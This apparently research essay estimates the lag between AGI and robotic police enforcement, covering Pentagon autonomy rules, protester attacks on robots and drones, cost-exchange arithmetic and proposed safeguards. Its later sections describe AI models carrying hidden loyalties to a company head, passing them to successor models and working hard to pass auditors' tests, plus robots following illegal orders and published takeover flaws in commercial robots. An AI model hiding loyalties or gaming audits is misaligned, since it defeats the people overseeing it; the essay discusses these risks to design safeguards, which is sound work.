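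The rules are now under revision. The research group LawAI notes that the defence act Congress passed in December 2025 called for a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires testing and reliable control. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December. In a letter about the revision, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent American troops from being attacked by their own weapons, and warned that foreign adversaries could manipulate "hastily fielded systems".

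Congress may make the rules harder to change. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop the weapons, and that the weapons record how they chose targets. But the testing office that would enforce much of this faces a proposed two-thirds budget cut. In late October the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging lawmakers to put strong safeguards in the final bill.

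These rules can delay a weapon only while the government chooses to keep them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only doctrine and policy keep a person in control. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can find and track targets themselves, but an operator reportedly has to approve each attack. Removing that operator might take a change of procedure rather than years of engineering. The directive also binds only the Defense Department, so it would not apply to robots belonging to a city police force or the Department of Homeland Security.

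### How long fielding takes in practice

The armed Predator drone shows how fast a military can field a new weapon in wartime. The US Air Force first fired a missile from a flying Predator in February 2001. Officials then argued for months over who would pay for the armed version and who could order it to fire. They settled both questions within weeks of the 11 September attacks. On 7 October, less than eight months after the first test shot, a Predator fired a missile on the first night of the war in Afghanistan. Around the same time, the Pentagon's testing office concluded that the Predator was neither operationally effective nor suitable, partly because it performed poorly in bad weather.

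The crisis removed the legal and political delay almost at once, and the military went ahead despite the poor test results. But the Predator had been flying since 1994, so it already had crews, mechanics and a communications system. Only the missile was new, and only a few aircraft carried it at first. A police robot would probably take longer if its body, its software and the units operating it were all new. If the police already used the same model for patrols, authorizing it to use force could be much quicker.

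Singapore, which is not at war, plans to have humanoid robots working alongside officers in its police and prison services by 2028, according to *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028* (Sun, 2026). The government has committed 100 million Singapore dollars to a development centre, which opened in September with a mock prison cell, a bomb site and parts of a chemical plant. In 2025 it announced plans to introduce the robots by mid-2027, so the date may have slipped. The planned jobs include handling dangerous chemicals, examining bomb sites and searching prison cells. None of them requires a robot to restrain anyone, and the minister in charge says the aim is to support officers, not replace them. On this schedule, a wealthy state that started in 2025 would take about three years to develop humanoids and put them into supporting roles.

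American plans for humanoid border guards are less advanced. *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border* (Wilkins, 2026) relays a Fox News report that department officials have attended at least one presentation by Foundation, which builds humanoids for war. Its founder says it is also in talks with the Army, Navy and Air Force, but any contracts are still some way off. Earlier in 2026, Foundation sent two of its Phantom robots to the front in Ukraine, apparently for reconnaissance. A deployment that small gives little evidence of how long it would take to train and supply a force of thousands. Hangzhou's traffic robots show that police can put machines on the street sooner if the machines only give warnings.

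### Why crude force comes sooner

Whenever a robot uses force, a police force answerable to courts has to explain what the robot saw, why it acted and who was responsible, so it needs reliable records and an error rate low enough to defend. At 10,000 encounters a day, robots with an error rate of one in 100 would wrongly hurt or seize 100 people a day, and lawsuits and public anger would probably end the programme within weeks. An error rate of one in 10,000 would mean one person a day, which a police force might be able to defend, but proving that rate would take 300 days at the test site described earlier. A ruler who does not care about errors could skip the test, and one who accepts an error rate of one in 100 would need only three days of testing.

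Some armed forces may already accept cruder weapons. Russia began using the V2U attack drone in February 2025, according to Ukrainian intelligence cited by Just Security. The drone can reportedly choose and hit targets without an operator. A regime could use the same kind of weapon at home.

Even a ruler who does not care about the public has reason to want some of the tests. In a mutiny, loyal and rebel soldiers wear the same uniform, and robots that cannot tell them apart could destroy the units still on his side. He also needs to know that the robots will obey him and that no rival or programmer can take control of them. Those checks require skilled people whom he trusts, and a plotter among them could hide a flaw. AI could search the code for flaws far faster than people, but the ruler would then have to trust the AI.

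A government that is indifferent to injuries still has to train technicians. If the software worked and the robots were already a mature product, a brutal government might deploy a first force in its capital within a year, roughly as long as the armed Predator drone took. A nationwide force would take longer because it would need workshops, stocks of parts and radio networks in every province where the robots patrol.

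## How protesters and insurgents could slow robotic enforcement

The earlier example of the lag included one year for dealing with resistance. That estimate is hard to check because no population has yet fought a robot police force. The closest evidence comes from protests against police cameras and drones, attacks on driverless cars, security research on commercial robots, and the war in Ukraine.

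### What people have attacked so far

| Target | Recorded case | The owner's possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Hong Kong protesters felled lampposts that carried cameras (2019) | More cameras, of several kinds |
| Communications | Both armies in Ukraine jam drones | Cable control, self-guidance |
| Body | Crowds burned driverless cars in Los Angeles (2025) | Tougher machines that patrol in groups |
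| Software | Researchers took over Unitree robots (2025 and 2026) | Updates to every robot |
| Supply chain | A Hong Kong lamppost supplier quit (2019) | Several suppliers, or state-owned ones |
| Maintainers and operators | Both armies in Ukraine hunt drone crews | Distance and concealment |

In August 2019, Hong Kong protesters tore down streetlights fitted with cameras and sensors, which they suspected of using facial recognition. The government denied this. The city had about 50 of these lampposts, and police arrested 32 people on the night of the protest (Security Today, 2019). Privacy International's *Hong Kong protesters cut down and study the city's smart lampposts* reports that protesters felled 20 that year, and that the supplier ended its contract with the government because of the damage and threats to its staff. The protesters barely reduced surveillance, however, because tens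 of thousands of other cameras still covered the city (CNN, 2019).

On 12 November the same year, demonstrators in Santiago, Chile, pointed dozens of handheld lasers at a police drone until it veered off and fell. *Protesters use lasers to tackle heavily armed police* (Stubley, 2019) suggests that the light may have interfered with the drone's sensors.

Driverless cars may be the best stand-in for police robots, since they work in public with nobody on board to defend them. During protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in June 2025, people damaged at least six Waymo robotaxis and burned some of them, Fortune (2025) reported. TIME gives two possible motives, which are that the wrecks blocked traffic and that police can obtain footage from the cars' cameras. Waymo saw "no reason to believe" that anyone had singled out its cars, according to eWeek's *Waymo Robotaxis Torched in LA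 Protests*, but 404 Media reported that it paused service in the area. A ruler trying to clear the streets would have much more reason than a taxi company to keep sending machines into a riot.

The attacks continued in 2026. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes one that left a passenger helpless in the car. On 11 July a bystander filmed a man attacking another Waymo in East Hollywood, and police arrested the man, according to *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026). These cars are easy targets partly because their makers design them never to hurt anyone, and few people would approach a robot that was allowed to fight back.

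Software flaws could affect many more robots than lasers or fire, because robots of the same model usually run the same code. In September 2025, researchers disclosed a flaw that let someone nearby take complete control of four Unitree models, two of them humanoids. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports their warning that an infected robot could infect others by itself. Less than a year later, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme found another way to take over the G1, Unitree's $20,000 humanoid, after about three months of work. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, notes that Laflamme tried it on only two robots, so nobody knows how far it would spread.

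Unitree fixed the flaw in its online service within about two months of hearing about it. Flaws in the robots themselves take longer to fix. In late August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm that a corrected version existed. A police force would presumably buy better-protected machines, but whoever first found a flaw in them might use the robots instead of switching them off, as in the coups by hacking that Forethought describes.

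### From jamming to self-guiding drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the best record of how quickly a machine's owner can respond to countermeasures. Both armies broadcast radio noise to cut drones off from their operators. At one stage, Ukraine was losing an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 drones a month to this and other electronic attacks, according to Breaking Defense.

One answer was the fibre-optic drone, which trails a thin glass cable back to its operator and needs no radio link. Ukrainian developers demonstrated one to their army in 2022, but commanders thought it impractical. A 10-kilometre spool then cost about $3,000, nearly ten times as much as an ordinary first-person-view drone, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine scrambles to counter new Russian fiber optic drone threat* (2024). Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, dates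 the first documented Russian use to 7 March 2024 and says Ukrainians had copied the drone a week later.

Making them in quantity took much longer. According to UNITED24 Media's *Can Fiber-Optic Drones Be Stopped?*, a Russian producer announced serial production in November 2024, and more than 30 Ukrainian companies were making such drones by July 2025. In January 2025, Ukrainian jamming in Russia's Kursk region brought down every Russian drone except the fibre-optic ones, according to Russian accounts cited in Ukrainska Pravda's *A weapon entirely immune to jamming* (2025).

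Soldiers then hung nets over roads and positions to stop the cable-guided drones, and shot at them with shotguns. Trees also snag the cable and force pilots to fly slowly.

The other answer to jamming was to make drones guide themselves. *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo* (Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen, 2026) calls the loss of usable radio the main reason for developing AI-guided drones. Some of these lock on to a target that a person has approved and complete the attack even if the radio link fails. *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn) gives the Ukrainian TFL-1 as an example.

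In October 2025, Russian vehicles began to advance under thick fog, which blinded the ordinary cameras on most Ukrainian drones. Ukraine responded by fitting many of its drones with thermal cameras. Russian gains peaked at around 27 square miles a day in early December and fell to four by the end of the year, Axe reports for CEPA.

| Problem | Answer | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | First documented combat use of fibre-optic drones | About 2 years from the first demonstration |
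| Russian fibre-optic drones | First Ukrainian copy | 1 week |
| Russian fibre-optic drones | More than 30 Ukrainian makers | 16 months |
| Attacks in fog | Thermal cameras on many drones | 2 to 3 months |

New battlefield technology stayed useful for about seven months in 2022 but only four to six weeks by early 2025, according to The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025). Official approvals have not always kept up, and one Ukrainian charity waited nine months to get a mobile drone-repair workshop certified.

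A ruler could therefore expect to counter a single trick within weeks if new software were enough, and within several months if every robot needed a new part. A year is a reasonable estimate for dealing with resistance if protesters or insurgents find a few effective tricks one after another. AI could shorten the search for solutions, but buying and fitting new hardware, such as a million thermal cameras, would still take time.

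Protesters would probably adapt more slowly than either army, since they have no factories or defence budget. Jammers are also risky, because their signals give away their position. But armed groups can copy what states invent. Euromaidan Press (2025) reports that rebels in Mali have fibre-optic drones, and the Atlantic Council mentions similar reports about Sudanese militias and Mexican cartels.

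Successful jamming might also backfire. A ruler who kept losing contact with his robots would have a strong reason to let them act without human operators, who might refuse orders.

### What it costs to disable a robot

Cost exchange compares what attackers spend to disable a machine with what its owner spends to repair or replace it. According to Molloy, a Ukrainian interceptor drone costs $1,000 to $5,000, while the Russian attack drone it can destroy costs about $35,000. Even at $5,000, an interceptor that hits costs about a seventh as much as its target.

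Civilians can do even more damage relative to what they spend. Police in Denver think one man has thrown eggs at Waymo cars about 30 times since September 2026. Waymo says it has had to take cars out of service and pay up to $2,000 for cleaning (Stumpf, *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*). The eggs would have cost a few dollars each time.

For a police robot, the calculation also has to include failed attempts:

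exchange ratio = price of the robot ÷ (cost of an attempt ÷ chance of success)

Suppose the robot costs $20,000, like the G1, and an attempt costs $400, the top of the range that Just Security gives for a first-person-view drone. If one attempt in five destroys a robot, then

$20,000 ÷ ($400 ÷ 0.2) = 10

The government loses $10 for every dollar that the resisters spend. Cheaper robots change this quickly.

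| Price of a robot | Government's loss per dollar resisters spend | Government's bill for 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $10.00 | $20 million |
| $5,000 | $2.50 | $5 million |
| $1,600 | $0.80 | $1.6 million |

At the last price, which is what a basic Chinese four-legged robot costs now, the resisters spend more than the government. They would also run out of money sooner, because a state can tax or sell oil, while a protest movement mostly relies on donations.

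Money is not the resisters' main cost, however. Each attempt carries some risk that the police will identify the person who made it:

people caught = robots destroyed × chance of identification per attempt ÷ chance of success

If the police identify the attacker one time in ten, the movement loses 500 people for every 1,000 robots it destroys. If better surveillance raises that to one time in two, it loses 2,500. In Denver, the cars' own cameras filmed the man who egged them, and police traced the car he was driving. He is still free because prosecutors doubt that egging a car without damaging it is a crime, but that doubt would not stop a ruler from punishing him.

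### How much delay the losses add

Suppose factories deliver a steady number of robots each month and resisters destroy a fixed share *d* of those in service. The force then reaches its planned size after

months = −ln(1 − *d* × planned size ÷ monthly deliveries) ÷ *d*

The table applies this to the example of 900,000 robots.

| Share destroyed each month | 50,000 delivered a month | 100,000 delivered a month |
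|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | 9 months |
| 2% | 22 months | 10 months |
| 5% | 46 months | 12 months |
| 10% | Never; the force levels off at 500,000 | 23 months |

Destroying large numbers of robots can delay a slow build-up by years, but it delays a fast one much less. If AI speeds up robot production, this kind of resistance becomes less effective.

Sustaining a loss rate of 5% would be extremely difficult. Against a nearly complete force, the resisters would have to destroy 45,000 robots a month. If one attempt in five succeeded, that would take 225,000 attempts, and if the police identified one attacker in ten, the movement would lose 22,500 people every month. Only a national revolt could sustain that. Overwhelming the robots in one place is more realistic. Destroying 1,000 robots around a parliament would take 5,000 attempts, which a very large crowd might manage in a day, and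 that can be long enough for a government to fall.

A shared software flaw could do the same damage without a crowd. Attacks on supplies might also work better than the monthly figures suggest, since a humanoid needs precise parts from a few makers. Horowitz and colleagues point out that Ukraine's drone industry has withstood Russian strikes partly because its many workshops are scattered. A robot factory the size of a car plant would be much easier to find, though also easier to guard. Domestic protesters could do little about a supplier abroad.

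### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Resisters have some advantages against machines that they lack against people. They can improvise many kinds of attack, and the government has to protect every robot against all of them. They can also stop a robot without having to win anyone over. Many people who would never hurt a police officer might be willing to wreck a machine, and wrecking one doesn't cause a death that could turn the public against them.

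The government's main advantage is that it can learn from every loss. When a crowd finds a way to blind one robot, the others can send the recording to engineers, or to an AI that designs a fix, and every robot can have the new software by the next morning. Protesters have to share what they learn without revealing it to the police. AI that reads messages and matches faces would make this harder, and would help the police find the organisers before they acted.

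Software security is less one-sided. AI can help either side search for flaws, and might do in days what would take one researcher three months. Defenders can examine their own code before anyone else sees it and repair all their machines at once. But they have to find nearly every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one, and outsiders can buy the same commercial robot and study it. A government with the best AI and its own robot design would probably win this contest, but one that relied on imported robots and slow updates might lose.

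AI seems likely to help a well-organised state more than its opponents, mainly because it makes secrecy harder. The advantage would be smaller if the state's programmers sympathised with the protesters, since they could reveal flaws that no outsider would find.

### Non-violent resistance against machines

Robots also raise the question of whether resisters should use force at all. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, mostly against governments or occupiers. About 53% of the non-violent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Chenoweth later found lower success rates for revolutions since 2010, at under 34% for non-violent ones and about 8% for violent ones.

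Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference partly to size, since far more people will join a march than an armed group. Police are also more likely to have relatives and neighbours in a large, varied crowd, which makes them hesitate to shoot. In Leipzig on 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched against the East German government, and the armed forces waiting for them held their fire. Robots would not have hesitated, so non-violent movements facing them would lose one of their main strengths on the street.

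Protesters and insurgents would still be able to slow robotic enforcement wherever the ruler depended on people. A strike by technicians could disable half of the working robots within days or weeks, and officials, power workers and suppliers could also refuse to cooperate.

Armed resistance could eliminate this advantage. Drone operators are now among the most valuable targets in Ukraine, and insurgents might likewise attack the people who run and repair the robots. Frightened technicians would have good reason to move into guarded barracks and rely on the ruler for protection. Attacks would also give the ruler an excuse to loosen the rules on using force, and give his supporters a reason to accept the change.

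Wrecking machines without hurting anyone falls between peaceful protest and armed attack. It might keep more public sympathy than shooting would, but burning vehicles frighten bystanders, and some people who would join a peaceful march would stay at home. We can't tell from the figures on past campaigns how robots would change this balance, because none of those movements faced them. Movements may also have chosen to stay peaceful where they already had a better chance of winning.

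The case for non-violence weakens as the ruler's staff shrinks. If robots did nearly all the repairs and a few hundred loyal people supervised them, a peaceful movement would have hardly anyone to win over. Armed resistance would be no more likely to succeed, because a state that could automate repairs could probably also replace robots faster than resisters could destroy them.

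## The interval between AGI and robotic enforcement as time for safeguards

As long as robots need human operators, technicians and arrest teams, a ruler cannot fully replace his enforcers. If AGI arrives years before robots can do without these people, a country has time to make robotic coercion harder to attempt. During those years, people would already have seen what very capable AI can do, and the officers, engineers and factory workers a ruler needed could still refuse to help him.

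The build-up would also be hard to hide. Forethought points out that building a private army today takes many people a long time, so others would notice and shut it down. To make the robots for the example police force in a year, a government would need two huge plants and 5.4 million planetary reducers, nearly twice the world's present output. But a factory that makes warehouse robots may look like one that makes robot prison guards. Forethought therefore recommends overseeing factories according to what they could make, whatever their owners intend.

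AGI could also help design the safeguards, for example by searching a draft law for loopholes or simulating how a chain of command might fail. But a president's lawyers could use the same AI to find ways round the law, so Forethought recommends giving auditors and representatives of all parties access to AI that is good at strategy.

### How much of the lag is usable

Governments have to notice the danger, agree on what to do and enact it, which includes training inspectors and changing machines as well as passing laws. So

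usable time = lag − (time to notice + time to agree + time to enact)

The time this takes varies widely. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, while the European Union's AI Act entered into force more than three years after it was first proposed. The response times in the table are illustrative.

| Time to notice + agree + enact | 2-year lag | 5-year lag | 15-year lag |
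|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency: 3 + 3 + 6 months | 1 year | 4 years | 14 years |
| Ordinary law: 1 + 1 + 1 years | 1 year too late | 2 years | 12 years |
| Treaty: 1 + 3 + 2 years | 4 years too late | 1 year too late | 9 years |

If robotic enforcement came two years after AGI, only an emergency response would be in time, and emergency laws often give the executive more power, as the Patriot Act did. If the lag were fifteen years, even a slow treaty that took six years would leave nine to find and correct its mistakes.

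These figures overstate the time available, because some safeguards have to be in place long before the lag ends. In the eight-year illustration at the start, engineers finish designing the robot after three years, so any limit on the strength of its motors has to be set before then. If design takes the same share of other lags, that deadline comes nine months into a two-year lag, just under two years into a five-year lag, and about five and a half years into a fifteen-year lag. A country that needed three years to respond would meet the deadline only in the fifteen-year lag.

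A government that starts preparing a year before AGI gains a full year for safeguards in every scenario. AI could speed up drafting safeguards, but it could not make rival parties trust each other. Agreement might still come faster than usual. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world, and that effort on the necessary scale has many precedents.

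### What each safeguard would block

Most of the proposals for military AI come from Forethought. The limits on robots come from *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND about attackers who hijack robots.

| Safeguard | What it blocks | How a ruler might get round it | Needed before |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | A leader ordering robots to carry out a coup | Change the law or find a legal pretext | Armed robots enter service |
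| Divided control of military AI | One person commanding enough robots to seize power | Appoint loyal commanders | Armed robots enter service |
| Several independent suppliers | One company's hidden loyalties or software flaws reaching every robot | Use suppliers that all rely on the same AI | The army places large orders |
| Audits for secret loyalties | AI that secretly serves one person | Hide the loyalty too well for auditors to find | AI designs its own successors |
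| Limits on robot capabilities | Civilian robots becoming enforcers | Exempt the state's own robots | Mass sales |

AI that refused unlawful orders would restore part of the check that human soldiers provide, but its makers would have to decide what it does when the law is unclear. In one Forethought scenario, an army in a crisis trains its robots to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, and the robots follow some illegal orders. Forethought tentatively suggests a simpler rule, that autonomous weapons may never fire on the country's own citizens, which would leave only human soldiers to deal with an uprising.

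That rule is the most direct safeguard against robotic coercion, because it keeps enforcers human in the situations where their refusal matters most. To be effective, it would have to cover seizing and detaining people as well as shooting them. A ruler might try to evade it by declaring protesters to be foreign agents.

Forethought describes two ways to divide control. Each officer could command a small group of robots, so that a general had to go through human subordinates, or large groups could act only when several people approved, with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Suppose that a hundred officers each command 1% of the robots and that a plotter needs 10%, the share that Davidson thinks might be enough if the rest of the forces did nothing. The plotter has to recruit ten officers. If each has an even chance of reporting him, then

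chance that none of the ten reports him = 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

If he chose the officers for their loyalty and each has only a 5% chance of reporting him, the figure rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Divided control therefore protects a country only if the person it is meant to restrain does not appoint all the commanders.

Buying from several suppliers limits the damage one disloyal company can do. This helps little if the same AI company's models designed all the robots, so Forethought also wants the suppliers to draw on several AI projects. Forethought also suggests a remote off-switch that does not depend on the robot's neural network. A ruler who held the only switch could turn off any unit that refused to obey him, but giving courts or the legislature their own switches would create more targets for hackers.

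Vermeer and colleagues focus mainly on foreign states, criminals and AI that escapes control, so some of their measures would do little against a country's own ruler. For example, they suggest that robots should receive software updates only while plugged into authorised charging stations. This would stop a hacker from reprogramming a robot by radio, but most robots have to charge at least once a day, so a ruler who controlled the stations could reprogram nearly all of the robots within a day or two.

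Limits on strength and speed would work better against a ruler if makers built them into the hardware. A cleaning robot with motors too weak to hold an adult would still be too weak after any software update. Vermeer and colleagues recommend giving each robot only the strength, sensors and computing power its job requires, and banning AGI from the software that controls it. They acknowledge that such limits nearly always have an economic cost. A robot that lifts patients out of bed needs much of the strength it would take to carry a protester. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because some makers would ignore it and others would design around its wording.

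### Safeguards that have to come before AGI

AI systems that design later systems can pass on hidden loyalties. Forethought describes how the head of an AI company could tell the AI systems doing its research to make the next model secretly loyal to him. Each model would then do the same to its successor, until one of them controlled the army's robots. Auditing the robots when the army bought them might be too late, because the AI could put great effort into passing the tests.

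Such a loyalty is hard to hide while many engineers work on each model. Once AI does nearly all the work, few people may be able to notice it, and the AI that auditors use may have the same hidden loyalty. Forethought therefore recommends that several people review all the code, that different teams control different stages of development, and that auditors can examine a model's internals and training data. Developers should also store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places, so that others can check whether anyone has altered the model. A fingerprint cannot reveal a loyalty that was already there when training ended, so the earlier checks are still needed.

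These measures are most reliable while people still understand how each model was developed, and that period may be short. Claude already led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

Limits on robots also have to come early, because a software update can change machines that people already own. Vermeer and colleagues warn that millions of robots might be "a software update away" from serving an adversary with advanced AI. A government could also update robots in its own country to serve it. If humanoid output keeps doubling every nine months from Epoch AI's projected 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, factories will have made about 1.4 million by the end of 2029. If AGI arrives then and soon produces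 software that lets robots restrain people, a country with a third of those robots could have over 450,000 potential guards, half of the example police force, without building another factory.

Many of those robots would be too small, worn or weak for police work. But production, which would otherwise take up two to four years of the lag, could take much less time. The later AGI comes, the more robots there will be to update this way. Vermeer and colleagues argue for acting now because designs and standards are still easy to change and will become harder to change as robots spread.

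### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Contracts can limit what a government does with AI, and in 2026 the US government tried to remove such limits. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered his department in January to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. No American company had received this designation before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

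Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. The courts have so far disagreed. On 27 August, a federal judge in San Francisco permanently barred the government from enforcing a set of measures against the company, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley's (2026) *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*.

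On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case.

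Forethought had argued that contract terms are hard to remove because a government cannot change them alone. Anthropic did keep its terms, but the government could exclude the company, which says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. The government could also turn to another supplier. Having several suppliers protects the state from a disloyal company, but it also makes it easier for the state to replace a company that refuses its demands. A law that imposed the same limits on every supplier would solve this problem, as long as the legislature was willing to pass and defend it.

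A contract that permits any lawful use can still allow AI that refuses unlawful orders. The majority's worry about operations failing could still be an objection to such AI, because a robot might wrongly judge an order illegal and stop in the middle of a battle. A rule that restricted only the use of force against a country's own citizens would largely avoid this problem, because it would not apply in a war abroad.

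The case also shows that courts can be slow relative to a short lag. The appeals court had promised in April to move quickly, but it ruled 200 days after Anthropic sued, three weeks after the 180-day period for removing Claude had ended. A case of that length would take up more than a quarter of a two-year lag.

### Anthropic's training delay

An AI company can also try to postpone AGI itself. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first long stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data.

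*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project's model suggests the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the company's other research continues during the delay.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the rapid phase of AI progress would delay AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay such AI by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. During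 the wait, researchers would keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse.

A delay to AGI gives much less extra time before robots. Suppose that AGI comes four months later, and that robot output doubles every 9 months before AGI and every 6.6 months afterwards, as in the earlier example. If factories have not yet reached a million humanoids a year, then

delay in reaching a million a year = 4 × (1 − 6.6 ÷ 9) ≈ 1.1 months

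The lag shrinks by the other three months or so, because the robot industry keeps growing while AI developers wait. Slowing AI is therefore more useful for safeguards that must come before AGI, such as audits for secret loyalties, than for those that can follow it. Even for safeguards needed before AGI, four months is short compared with the year that an emergency response takes in the table. Lifland thinks the 14-day wait is also worthwhile as practice in slowing down.

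### If a ruler does not need robots

The time before robotic enforcement is less useful for building safeguards if a ruler can consolidate power without robots. A head of state might use AI to win elections, prosecute his opponents and remove the checks on his power, or use today's drones to suppress a frightened population. Once he controlled the legislature and the courts, he could repeal any safeguard on robots before any were delivered.

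Some safeguards should therefore be in place before robotic enforcement is possible. Forethought recommends having rules against using government AI for partisan purposes by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup. It also argues that many people who might seize power would act only if an easy chance arose. This is plausible for a company head who could make AI systems secretly loyal to them with one instruction, but less so for a president who has spent years removing his rivals.

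A ruler who took power without robots would still need human enforcers until robots could replace them, and safeguards already in place could make that period more dangerous for him. If a hundred officers shared control of the first robots, for example, he would have to replace many of them before he could rely on the machines. Doing so would warn the others while they still had forces of their own.

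### Rivalry between states

A government that expects a war may refuse to wait for any safeguard that slows its army. Forethought itself expects competition to push armies to rush deployment. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

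Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want the United States and China to lead an international agreement limiting the size of AI training runs. The two countries do not trust each other, so verification is a key part of the plan. Lifland thinks that reducing the risks of superintelligence to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far more than the United States could manage alone with its current lead over China. If such a treaty took six years, as in the table, and robotic enforcement came five years after AGI, negotiations would have to begin before AGI for the treaty to be in place in time.

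Rivalry is a weaker objection to most of the safeguards on military robots. An army has reason to check its robots for hidden loyalties and shared software flaws, because an enemy could exploit either. Buying from several suppliers may cost more than buying from one, but production can continue if one supplier's factory burns down. A ban on using autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens would not restrict their use in a foreign war.

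Testing is harder to reconcile with a race, because a rival may pull ahead during the trials. Limits on civilian robots could also make a country's manufacturers less competitive. Vermeer and colleagues would ban armed general-purpose robots with AGI from all civilian use, even if armies are allowed to have them. That would let a country arm against its rivals without putting weapons on household robots, but a ruler could still turn the army's robots on his own people unless others shared control of them.
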